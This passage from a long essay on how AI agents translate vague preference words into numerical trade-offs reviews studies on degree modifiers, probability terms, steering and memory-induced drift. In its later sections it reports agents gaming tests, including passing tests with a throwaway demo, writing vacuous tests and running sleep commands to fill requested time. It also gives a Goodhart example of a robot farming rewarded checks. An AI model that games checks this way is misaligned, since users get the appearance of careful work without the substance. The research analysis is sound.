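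*Eureka* (2023), by Ma and colleagues, added trial and error. GPT-4 wrote several reward programs, the system trained a simulated robot on each, and GPT-4 revised the best one after reading a summary of the results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But *Eureka* needs a separate score for success, such as how far the robot ran, to pick the best program. A score for "fast but careful" would already have to specify how much speed to trade for care, so the search can't determine that trade-off.

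Two papers applied the idea to public health. Behari and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Public Health*, considered ARMMAN, an Indian charity with too few health workers to phone every pregnant woman it serves. An official could ask in plain words for the calls to favour a certain group, and a language model would write a matching reward function. The researchers tested this in simulation. Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, addressed the problem that favouring one group takes calls away from others. Their language model proposed several reward functions, and a separate program chose among them using a user-selected rule for balancing the groups. The user can therefore see and change the trade-off rule without reading the reward code.

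The language model has a narrower role in Demirel and colleagues' system for mobile networks. It writes down the objectives and limits, and an optimiser tries different weights on a weight-conditioned policy until the network meets them. In one simulation, the request was to send as much data as possible while keeping one service 99.99% reliable. The optimiser chose a weight on packet size near 0 for the reliable service and about 0.45 for ordinary streaming. The reliable service met its target for 94% of the run.

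Those weights would have been hard to guess from the words. Raising the weight on packet size increased data flow only until the weight reached about 0.34. With a weight near 1, the policy sent such large packets that around 60% failed. A user who asked for "much more data" and got a weight of 0.9 would have received less. Searching for weights that produce the requested result avoids this problem, but it requires a result that a program can measure. The requests in these tests contained explicit figures. The search also can't find options that no weighted sum selects, such as route F.

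### The phrase in the prompt

Most users of coding agents and assistants now type what they want, and the agent acts on it without anyone writing down weights. This lets a language model interpret "careful" to include checking the labels as well as not spilling. Because the model isn't confined to weighted sums, it could respect a 3% limit and choose F. It can also take account of remarks that no designer planned for, such as "the patient in bed four has been waiting since lunch".

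The drawback is that nobody can look up the exchange rate. A tester can only estimate it by giving the agent the phrase and a series of choices. If the agent prefers C to both B and D, it is acting as if k lies between 1,500 and 5,000. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies a similar method to conversation. It fits a model of polite human speech to language models' behaviour and infers how much weight they put on being informative, on social aims, and on how they come across. Models that reason step by step put more weight on being informative than on social aims, and goals stated in the prompt shifted the weights predictably.

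A prompt can shift an agent's trade-off in the intended direction, just as telling people to be accurate shifts theirs. But weights estimated this way describe only how the agent chooses among the options the tester offered. An agent that acts as if k were 3,000 when it sees five routes in a table might act quite differently when it is halfway down a corridor, and a single k may not fit all its choices.

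*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an agent that lists the user's possible goals in ordinary language, gives each a probability, and updates the list during the conversation. This addresses a problem the paper cites from earlier work, in which language-model agents made assumptions early in a conversation that led to poor results. The list keeps the flexibility of words and makes the agent's interpretation visible, so a nurse could read "wants the tray within two minutes, 70%" and object. The agent would still need a further step to convert "would accept a short delay to avoid a spill" into seconds.

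### Checking, learning and uncertainty

| Design | What a user can check | Learning from choices | Uncertainty about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes weights | the numbers, and any stored rules | needs a separate method | none, since it gives one set of weights |
| Inference from words | the probabilities, if the designer displays them | built in | a probability for each set of weights |
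| A language model writes reward code | the code, for those who can read it | through another round of revision | none, since it gives one program |
| The phrase goes in the prompt | the behaviour, and any explanation | only as more text in the prompt | not stated, unless the agent keeps a list of goals |

Of the things in the table that users can check, a nurse would probably find the Bonn system's written rules easiest to read. These rules also determine the robot's behaviour least precisely, because a rule such as "keep well away from people" fits many different weights. The weights determine it more precisely, but they don't show the nurse how much of one goal the robot will give up for another.

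Learning from people's choices avoids translating words altogether. Hwang and colleagues got their best results from 25 choices. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learn what several teachers value from their choices, but don't try to learn how to balance one teacher against another. Their system produces policies with different balances and lets each person pick one. For the tray, the nurse would watch a few trips and choose. This only works if the nurse has time and the trips show the difference, which C and D seldom would.

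*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that learns from examples of a user's choices. The model tracks uncertainty only about which of two answers the user would prefer, so it doesn't produce a range for k.

For a single trip, a robot that uses a weighted sum gains little from keeping a range of values for k, because its best choice depends only on the average. If k is equally likely to be 1,000 or 11,000, the robot should choose as if it were 6,000 and take D. But the range affects whether the robot should seek more information and how much it should learn from feedback. A robot whose estimate is split between 1,000 and 11,000 has good reason to ask the nurse questions and to revise its estimate after one complaint, while a robot with k settled at 6,000 has no reason to ask and should hardly revise its estimate.

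*QuickLAP*'s formula assumes that the language model's proposed shifts in the reward weights are right on average and that its confidence scores reflect how often it is wrong. If the model is confident and mistaken, the result stays close to its proposal, and the user's steering, which could have corrected the mistake, has little effect.

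## What numbers language models give to degree words

Words such as "slightly", "very" and "drastically" are *degree modifiers*, which shift or scale the degree that another word expresses. After watching the robot take option B, a nurse might ask it to be "slightly more careful" next time. In most of the systems above, a language model would have to turn "slightly" into a number. Tabach measured how one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turns ten such words into numbers.

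### Ten words and five numbers

The model controlled how imaginary architects divided their time among three tasks, and it could act only by calling a tool with percentages that added up to 100. In the simplest condition, Tabach asked for the architects to spend "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation, changing only the degree word between requests. Tabach repeated each request 30 times in separate sessions, first with the model's randomness setting at 0 and then at 0.7. There were 6,620 runs across all conditions. The table shows results at the lower setting. Its last column comes from a second condition, in which the request also stated the current share.

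| Word | Median share, no starting level given | Response at a starting level of 89% |
|---|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% | a small increase in every run |
| moderately | 45% | a small increase in every run |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% | no action in any run |
| dramatically | 70% | no action in 29 of 30 runs |
| drastically | 70% | an increase to about 91%, but no action in 2 of 30 runs |

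Without a starting level, the ten words produced only five different medians. Replacing "slightly" with "somewhat" would have changed nothing, because the four weakest words gave 50% in all 30 runs. "Moderately" produced a lower number than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as advice to keep things moderate. The answers still broadly followed the order of strength that Tabach assumed, with a rank correlation of 0.845. Increasing the randomness spread the answers out but did not separate the weak words properly.

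The 50% is hard to interpret because Tabach never tried the request without a degree word. If "more time on innovation" also produces 50%, the four weak words had no effect. We know the tool worked because when the request contained an exact share, the model set that share.

### How the starting level changes the answer

The second condition used ten starting levels, from 0% to 89%. The starting level alone accounted for 78.2% of the variation in the ranks of the answers, and the word alone accounted for 7.9%.

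This tenfold difference makes the model look worse than it was, because the measure uses the final share instead of the change. A perfectly consistent model could give each word a fixed meaning, adding 1 percentage point for the weakest word, 2 for the next, and so on up to 10, wherever it started. With Tabach's ten starting levels, the starting level would still account for about 99% of the variation in that model's final shares.

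The word's effect shrank as the starting level rose, which is better evidence. From a start of 0% or 5%, the stronger words ended about 40 points above the weaker ones. From 50%, they ended 5 points above, and from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. At starting levels up to 25%, the word accounted for 65.3% of the variation and the starting level for only 12.5%. At starting levels between 32% and 75%, the word accounted for 6.5% and the starting level for 88.0%.

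The size of the change a degree word implies should depend somewhat on the starting level, because the standard for a "large" change depends on context, just as the standard for "fast" does. A robot asked to be slightly faster could reasonably save 24 seconds on a 240-second trip but only 8 on an 80-second one. There is also less room to move near a limit. If each word closed a fixed fraction of the distance to 100%, a gap of 40 points between strong and weak words at 0% would shrink to 20 points at 50% and 10 at 75%. Haiku's gap shrank to 5 points and then to zero, so limited room explains only part of it.

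At 89%, the model left the shares unchanged in response to some words, usually replying that they had to add up to 100%. Declining an impossible request can be sensible, but the model didn't do it consistently. It nearly always acted on "drastically" and nearly always failed to act on "dramatically", though Tabach had put the two words at the same strength. "Drastically" may work like "as much as possible", which an agent can still satisfy when little room is left. If a robot behaved this way, a nurse who asked for "considerably" more care than option D might get D again, even though E was available.

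These results come from one small model and one invented task, and cover only requests for increases. Tabach set the order of the words by judgement and had no human answers for comparison, so people might well bunch the same words together too.

### Adverbs as multipliers

There is an older theory of what numbers people give to such words. The psychologist Norman Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some adverbs multiply the value of the adjective they modify. Leaving out two scaling factors, the version Cliff published in 1959 is

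value of the phrase = adverb's multiplier × adjective's value + a constant

Nouwen's *Vacuity in models of intensification* lists some of Cliff's multipliers: 0.555 for "slightly", 0.685 for "somewhat", 1.317 for "very" and 1.593 for "extremely". "Good" is valued at 1.078 and "bad" at −1.025. Ignoring the constant, multiplying these gives 0.60 for "slightly good", 1.72 for "extremely good" and −1.63 for "extremely bad".

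A designer can't apply these multipliers directly to the tray, because Cliff's scale has a neutral zero between unfavourable and favourable, and neither seconds nor spill chances have such a point. Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1995), in *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers*, also found that the multiplicative rule didn't fit the answers of people who responded to phrases both with and without the adverb. They noted earlier research in which adverbs often had little effect when each person saw only one version.

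Nouwen gives an example of this from a 1993 survey. On average, people said they were satisfied with life on 3.92 days a week. When the same people were asked about being "very satisfied", the average fell to 2.17. But people who saw only the "very satisfied" question gave an average of 3.68, close to the first group's figure for "satisfied".

Each of Tabach's sessions contained a single degree word, so Haiku, like the people who saw only "very satisfied", had no other degree word to compare it with. People might not distinguish "slightly" from "somewhat" under those conditions either. In ordinary use, a nurse often gives a comparison, for example by asking for more care and then adding "no, only slightly". Testing requests with both words in one conversation would show whether a model distinguishes them when it can compare them.

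Linguists disagree about how much meaning degree adverbs have of their own. Nouwen attributes to Bennett and Goodman the view that "very" has almost none, and that listeners infer a higher standard because the speaker bothered to add a word. Nouwen thinks this goes too far, because "terribly" conventionally signals a high degree and "pretty" a middling one, in keeping with their original meanings.

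A designer can set the numbers in the prompt instead of leaving them to the model. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) did this when it used GPT-5 to score about 100 words for a study of online arguments about Brexit. The prompt fixed ten reference points, including 0.3 for "somewhat", 0.7 for "very" and 1.0 for "completely", so that scores from separate runs shared a scale. Somebody still has to choose the numbers, and scales differ. "Extremely" is 2.8 times as strong as "somewhat" on this scale and 2.3 times as strong on Cliff's.

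### Words for probability

Researchers have measured how models interpret words like "likely" much more thoroughly, partly because psychologists had already collected decades of human answers. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that such words had very little influence on early models like GPT-2 without extra training. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that models from the time of GPT-4 matched people's answers for some English words but not all, with further differences when the prompts were in a Chinese context.

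*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) is the broadest comparison. It asked 19 models to give 11 probability expressions a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did. Their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but were higher for the rest.

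The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. An agent that aimed for 37 would suit neither group. There was weak evidence that the models' answers shifted upward more for "unlikely" than for "likely".

Asking for an explanation generally made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. It also introduced some new mistakes. For instance, GPT-5.4-nano once reversed the scale while explaining its answer and gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

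Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model matched words to numbers consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse. By this measure, Tabach tested one of the less consistent models, which is a reason to expect larger ones to do better with "slightly" and "somewhat".

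Matching the human averages would not be enough for the tray robot. If the nurse says a spill should be "unlikely", all five options probably qualify, since even A spills only 8% of the time. People also adjust their reading to how serious the event is, so "unlikely" may mean a smaller chance when the tray holds blood samples.

What a model learned in training can also distort the numbers it gives to uncertainty words. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, presented sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than an individual person did. They then used true and false trivia statements. The answer should depend only on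 what the speaker said, but the six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. People showed a much smaller difference.

All ten models are old by late 2026 standards, and the size of the effect may have changed. The effect would matter to an agent that combines what people tell it with its own observations. Suppose the nurse says the lift is probably out of order, but the robot has some evidence that it works. The robot should first estimate how confident the nurse is and then weigh that against its own evidence. If it has already used that evidence to lower the probability it assigns to the nurse's "probably", it counts the evidence twice.

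*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) appears to contradict the close match that Petridis and colleagues found. The study compiled human values for 115 phrases and fitted a separate set for GPT-4o. "Very likely" was 0.853 for people but 0.355 for GPT-4o, and "almost certain" was 0.92 for people but 0.677 for GPT-4o.

Petridis and colleagues asked models what the words mean, whereas Duan and colleagues fitted each phrase's value to how often GPT-4o's answers containing that phrase were correct on science questions. A model can give a sensible definition of "very likely" and still use the phrase for answers that are often wrong. The individual fitted values also look unstable, since GPT-4o's value for "likely" was exactly 0 while its value for "I think" was 0.71.

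The second kind of measurement matters to an agent's user when the agent reports back. If a coding agent writes that its fix "very likely" works, the user needs to know how often the agent's past fixes worked when it described them that way. Fitted values predicted correctness better than the human ones. On one set of school mathematics problems, the chance that a correct GPT-4o answer scored higher than an incorrect one was 0.41 with the human values, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.6 with the fitted values.

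### Tests on "strong", "weak" and "many"

Gradable adjectives have been studied less. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. The prompt described a tug-of-war game in which players' strength averaged 50. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each cut-off for "Jack is strong", from 0 to 100, and compared these with cut-offs that 60 people set on a slider.

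The model did well on "strong", including phrases such as "very strong". It also handled comparison classes. When the prompt gave separate averages for beginners, intermediate players and professionals, its answers resembled people's for 17 of 18 sentences, even when a sentence said only that Jack was strong "for someone new to the game". But it did poorly on "weak" because its cut-offs were too high, so it would count too many players as weak. It also failed on some sentences with "not". A request for a trip that is "not too slow" contains both a negative word and a negation.

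The comparison-class result may not apply to the robot, because the prompt supplied the average for every league. The robot would have to find out what trip times the nurse considers normal.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test directly on current models. The closest later work, *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), compared how people and models that accept images use words for quantity. Models that reason before answering put words such as "few" and "many" in roughly the human order, whereas ordinary instruction-following models did not. As with "likely", though, the reasoning models' numbers still differed from people's. For "many", the middle half of their answers lay between 30% and 50%, compared with 40% to 80% for people.

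### Turning a preference up by degrees

Instead of an adverb, a user could try a percentage, such as "be 10% more careful". Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tested such instructions on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. The model chose between a stock-market fund and US government bonds after being told to be more risk-averse than usual by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. Its probability of choosing the bonds rose, but in sudden jumps. The probability also jumped for GPT-5.5, even when the percentage changed in much finer steps between −10% and 10%.

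Chen and colleagues compared this with *steering*, which changes the model's internal activity directly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that separates this activity into features that each roughly match a concept. As they increased a feature that an existing catalogue labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts", the probability of choosing bonds now rose smoothly. Unlike steering, the instructions also changed some answers that shouldn't depend on risk aversion.

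The smoothness was partly built into this test, because Chen and colleagues had chosen steering strengths to aim for evenly spaced probabilities. A separate test didn't have that problem. Gemma labelled about two million news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price, while the researchers either steered a feature for positive sentiment or told the model to be some percentage more negative or positive. They applied the same steering strength to every alert. The table gives the share of alerts that the model labelled positive. The two methods' settings are in different units, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful.

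| Setting | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| −50 | 61.6% | 0.2% |
| −30 | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 30 | 70.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

An instruction to be 30% more negative almost eliminated positive labels, and higher percentages made hardly any difference. An instruction to be 50% more positive produced slightly fewer positive labels than an instruction to be 30% more positive.

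A sudden change in a choice isn't always a fault. The tray robot also switches abruptly from B to C as k rises, but its designer can calculate the switch point in advance. No one can do that for "10% more risk-averse" because nobody has said what quantity should rise by 10%.

Steering also has weaknesses. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompts were better overall than steering at producing a requested behaviour, especially a specific one. On a similar Gemma model, the best steering method's score fell from 2.94 for the broadest requests to 1.72 for the most specific, while prompts stayed at around 3.0. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the better method depended on the behaviour. On a Llama model, steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 against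 89.1).

If these results carry over to carefulness, steering might work for making an agent more cautious in general, while a specific request such as "check the labels before you leave" would work better as an instruction. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models as an online service seldom give users.

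## Preferences applied with the wrong comparison class, scope or measure

An agent can know what "fast" and "careful" mean and still misapply them. It may compare a job with something other than what the user has in mind, apply a preference in a setting where it doesn't belong, or measure care by something that only tends to go with it.

### Quick compared with what

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a "quick" rewrite of a billing program, and "quick" means at least 20% faster than is typical, the margin used earlier for the tray robot. The user has in mind a colleague, who would need a working day, or 480 minutes, so the user would be happy with anything up to 384 minutes. The agent's own jobs typically take ten minutes, so it aims for eight. If proper testing would bring the job to 25 minutes, the agent skips it to save 17 minutes that the user would hardly have noticed. Conversely,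 an agent that spends an hour on a task because an hour is quick for a person may annoy a user who is used to getting answers within a minute.

Language models have a reason to estimate time on a human scale. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that their training text describes how long people take, but they have no access to their own speed, which depends on the hardware. GPT-5's estimate before starting a task was typically 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. They often predicted tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took a few seconds. The estimates of two small open models had no significant relation to the actual times. GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by apparent difficulty. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-looking one finished sooner, it identified the longer task only twice.

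Newer agents do better, though most of their errors are still in the same direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to forecast how long they would need for 222 tasks, including coding, computer use and research. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while the median time taken was 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. In a preliminary study, Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol about three times longer. These agents can therefore distinguish a professional's time from their own when a question specifies which one it means, but the word "quick" doesn't specify either.

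An agent that overestimates how long its work will take may also skip steps it has time for. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual time. If a user wants the work back within 15 minutes and a full check would take six, Sol might expect the check to take 18 and skip it.

Specifying a working time in minutes helps some agents more than others. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko requested 16 times as much time on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

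The evidence for this misreading is thin. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that models can associate token counts with elapsed time, which suggests they have some basis for judging duration. But these studies mostly concern clock time, not money or effort, and no experiment appears to compare what users and agents mean by a "quick" job. Agents misjudge their own speed, and it is reasonable to expect this to affect how they interpret "quick".

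### A habit from home in a work setting

Many agents keep notes about their users between conversations. Suppose the nurse once told the tray robot that a spilled drink is as bad as a ten-minute delay. This was correct for drinks, but the robot stored it as "accepts up to 600 seconds to avoid a spill". The next day the tray holds blood samples, for which k is really 18,000. Still using 600, the robot takes route B, which is equivalent to a delay of 800 seconds (80 + 0.04 × 18,000), when route E would have been equivalent to 330.

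*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEMDRIFT, a benchmark designed to provoke this kind of error. It contains 105 invented work tasks, three for each combination of five personal traits and seven fields, such as healthcare, finance and law. The traits are impatience, frugality, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. For each task, the model makes one tool call with no personal memories, one with neutral memories, and one with memories that show the trait. All the memories concern private life, so none should affect the work.

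In one task, a user named Marcus asks the agent to merge a supplier's new products into a live online shop, days before a promotion. The agent's memories of him say that he takes showers of under three minutes, skims novels and never backs up his phone. Without these memories, the agent chose the most thorough validation, the deepest search for duplicates and a snapshot that would let staff undo the merge. In one run with them, it chose the quickest validation and a shallower duplicate search, but kept the snapshot. Two of the three important settings were worse, so the *degradation rate* for that run was 2/3.

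| Model | Neutral memories | Memories showing a trait | Impatience only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Dabas and colleagues say that the benchmark measures "susceptibility, not prevalence", so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to provoke as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the benchmark contains the most successful attempts. On a five-point scale of drift, the first drafts averaged 1.86 and the second drafts 3.37. The rates also count every change for the worse equally, so a drop from "comprehensive"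 validation to "standard" counts as much as a drop to "quick".

Opus could see each tool's settings while writing the memories, so some memories contained the same words as the settings, such as "quick". To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios for the same trait and checked that they shared no words with the new request or its settings. After the swap, the effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Shared vocabulary therefore strengthens the error, but models also make the error without it.

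Software that manages an agent's memory can make the problem harder to spot. In another test, a simulated user mentioned a habit during a short chat, and one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace or SimpleMem) selected what to store. The systems often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. An agent that reads only "prefers quick checks" cannot tell that the user was talking about packing a suitcase. The degradation rate was between 0.35 and 0.41 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

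Real tools have settings open to the same error. Dabas and colleagues had a language model examine 6,062 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to software. It flagged 608, or 10%, as having settings that might drift. The researchers then tried to provoke drift in copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 made a healthcare project's code public instead of private. This test also used memories designed to cause the error, so the 10% is the share of tools flagged as vulnerable, not the share that have gone wrong.

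The team also found the direction in which Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity shifts when the model is explicitly told to, say, favour speed. The personal memories shifted its activity in the same direction. Pushing the activity back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted. At least in this model, a story about short showers seems to act partly like an instruction to favour speed.

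Two defences were tested, and neither was sufficient. Telling GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each memory and ignore irrelevant ones lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from MEMDRIFT, where private life and work are easy to tell apart, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. An example of a harder case is a note that someone follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which is relevant to planning meals because it suggests that they are vegetarian.

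Some preferences should carry over from one task to another. "We can't have spills on this ward" applies to both drinks and samples, and the nurse would be annoyed to have to repeat it. An agent that ignored all its memories would make fewer errors of scope, but it would also lose the preferences that still apply.

### Counting checks instead of care

An agent can time its work to the second but has no equally precise measure of care, so it may fall back on counting something visible, such as the number of checks.

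A coding agent's care is often measured by counting the tests it writes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* compared six models on the same 500 software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. GPT-5.2 may simply be the better programmer, so a comparison within one model is more informative. When prompted to write tests, GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more output but solved the same number of issues, 359. It solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

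More tests can still be useful. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 projects and had three coding agents replace them. They then planted small bugs in the code, and on average each agent's tests caught more of them than the human tests did. But Claude Code wrote over seven times as many tests as people had, and each covered 2.2 lines of code on average, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for one by OpenAI's agent Codex. Claude Code also had the highest share of vacuous tests, which still passed when the researchers replaced the functions with stubs that did nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, found that better models write fewer and more precise tests.

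Tests are least reliable when they contain the same mistake as the code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had written so far. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents got no feedback. They completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but only 51% of the sequences on average. They tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, although these tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. After a miss, the next request failed about twice as often. When models judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. A user who had asked for careful work would have seen passing tests whether or not the code was correct.

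*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined similar failures in programs that simulate physical structures. In 71 of the failed submissions (28.5%), the program and the calculation used to check it shared an unvalidated assumption or error. One program passed all its own tests but failed all six benchmark checks. In another case, the agent revised the tests but not the program. The tests then passed, but the program failed three of five benchmark checks.

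Agents can also satisfy a test without doing the work it is meant to check. In *Building to the Test* (2026), an agent had to build a software library. When it had access to the tests, it passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. When the tests were hidden, it built too little of the library.

Time can be a poor measure of effort. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a full period and do the task as well as they could. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. In such cases, a user who asks for "a good hour on this" to get thorough work gets the hour without the thoroughness.

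### Why the count stops working

Suppose the nurse's k is 3,000. Stopping to steady the cups takes the robot ten seconds and lowers the chance of a spill by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 seconds to the nurse, for a net gain of five seconds. Glancing at the tray takes one second and prevents no spills, so the nurse loses one second. A designer notices that careful nurses often check their trays and decides to reward the robot with the equivalent of 20 seconds per check.

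| Kind of check | Value to the nurse | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| stop and steady the cups | 15 − 10 = +5 s | 20 − 10 = +10 s |
| glance at the tray | 0 − 1 = −1 s | 20 − 1 = +19 s |

The robot will glance at the tray as often as it can. A bigger reward wouldn't help, because a glance would still have a nine-second advantage over a proper check.

The designer was right that the number of checks was a good sign of care among nurses, because nobody was checking just to raise the count. Once the robot is rewarded for each check, it looks for the easiest way to do more of them, which may not be the way that prevents spills. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. A more capable agent can make the problem worse because it is better at finding easy ways to raise the score.

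Speed doesn't have this weakness when the user's goal is to finish sooner, because the time saved is what they want. A robot rewarded for both speed and checks will therefore be fast but mostly just look careful.

A measure can be bad even when the agent isn't chasing a score. Cuadron and Gupta did not reward agents for writing tests, and the tests may have missed mistakes simply because the agents had missed them too. Changing the reward wouldn't fix such a blind spot, but outside information can. When agents learned from a message that verification had failed and could try one repair, they completed 59% of sequences, up from 51%.

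### Why users don't see the misreading coming

The user could often prevent these errors by adding a few words, such as "quick, but run all the tests" or "only for drinks", but people tend not to realise that they need to. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002), speakers tried to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence and then estimated whether the listener had understood. They overestimated how often they had succeeded. People who overheard them, and who also knew the intended meaning, did not consistently overestimate, so knowing the meaning can't fully explain the speakers' error.

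A University of Chicago news article, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that the study used 40 pairs of people and sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun". Speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous but still thought their intonation made the meaning clear. According to the article, when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. Listeners misunderstood only 39% of the sentences overall, so 46% may instead be the share of misunderstandings that speakers failed to notice. Listeners were just as confident when they were wrong, so their confidence gave speakers no warning.

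The same thing happens in hospitals. The University of Chicago's *All research* describes a study of interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern didn't identify the point the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the handovers highly. The same page cites evidence that people overestimate how well they communicate even more with close friends. Users may become similarly overconfident with an agent that has worked for them for months, though these studies involved only people.

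*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) groups such errors under "Common-Ground Overestimation", the mistaken belief that the other party shares one's background knowledge. A nurse who knows the tray holds blood samples may think "careful" already conveys this.

The agent often fails to fill in what the user leaves out. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs of an agent that used everyday apps. In 11 of them, the agent had acted without getting information it needed. For example, an agent asked to delete a payment card from all apps might delete it from one and assume no other app had stored it. A user who thinks the request was clear has little reason to look for such an omission.

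The table lists signs that users or designers can look for, and a way to check each suspicion.

| Misreading | Cause | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison class | The user and the agent have different typical times in mind for the job | The agent skips useful checks to save time the user didn't need, or takes far longer than the user expected | Compare the agent's forecast with its logged times and with how long the user would have waited |
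| Wrong scope | The agent applies a preference without the setting it came from | A setting changes for no reason connected with the task | Repeat the request in a test environment without memories and compare the settings |
| Wrong measure of care | A count of checks stands in for the errors they prevent | The number of checks rises but the number of errors found later does not fall | Plant known faults and count how many the checks catch |
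| Wrong measure of effort | Time spent stands in for useful work | The result stops changing long before the agent finishes | Look at what the agent did in the last part of the run |

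## Asking, acting on a guess and showing the interpretation

An agent that can't tell how much its user minds a spill can ask, or it can pick a route based on a guess. A question takes up the user's time, so it is worth asking only if a wrong guess would be worse for the user than the interruption. A wrong guess can do little harm even when the agent knows little about what the user wants.

### What a wrong guess costs

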